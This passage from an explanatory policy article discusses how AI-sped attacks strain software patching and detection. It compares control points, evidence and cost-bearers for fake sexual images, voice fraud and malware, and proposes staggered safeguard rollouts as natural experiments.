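The difficulty, as the Firefox test of GLM-5.3 showed, is getting the fix to everyone before attackers learn to exploit the flaw it reveals. Take an invented program with 200 million users, half of whom haven't updated by the end of the first day, with the number halving again each day after that. If attackers need a week to study the fix, the number still exposed is:

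200 million × 0.5⁷ ≈ 1.6 million

If AI lets attackers do it in one day, the figure is 100 million. Automatic updates therefore matter more as attackers get faster. But many updates can't be installed automatically, because organisations such as hospitals first have to check that they won't break equipment. Attackers will tend to move towards these organisations, a shift known as displacement.

Patching also doesn't stop intruders who use a stolen password, get an employee to open a malicious attachment or misuse the victim's own legitimate tools. To catch them, defenders need software and staff able to spot unusual behaviour, such as an office computer suddenly copying every file on the network.

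Detection works unevenly. Unit 42's parent company says it blocked the fake recipe app at every customer the app reached, but staff at one important organisation didn't notice when US government testers broke in. AI-written malware may make it less useful to look for files that match known examples, but ransomware eventually has to lock many files, and that is much harder to disguise.

### Who can act, and who pays

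| Harm | Narrowest point of control | Evidence that it works | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake sexual images | Two app stores and a few search engines, for casual users | Openly advertised nudify apps had gone from store searches by June 2026, but no study has shown fewer victims | Stores, app makers and adults with legitimate uses; victims, where removal depends on complaints |
| Voice fraud | The bank transfer | A few cases in which time exposed the fraud; little direct evidence on total losses | Banks, and customers whose honest payments are late |
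| Malware | The software maker's update | Strong for a known flaw once the update is installed; weak against stolen passwords | Software makers, and every organisation that has to install updates and watch its network |

Whoever could prevent a harm most cheaply doesn't always bear its cost. Britain's refund rule tries to correct this for fraud by making banks bear the cost of refunds. No similar rule applies to an app store that sells an unsafe face-swap app, and the store may take a share of the price. Software makers rarely pay for the damage when criminals exploit flaws in their products, although the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is due to make them provide security updates from December 2027.

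Researchers could learn a lot from these changes if they prepared in advance. For example, an app store could require nudity filters in some countries a few months before others, and schools in both groups could record how many incidents they dealt with. If incidents fell only where the rule applied, at least some users had given up. If incidents stayed level while visits to nudify websites rose, users had mostly moved to those sites, and search engines would be the next place to try a safeguard.
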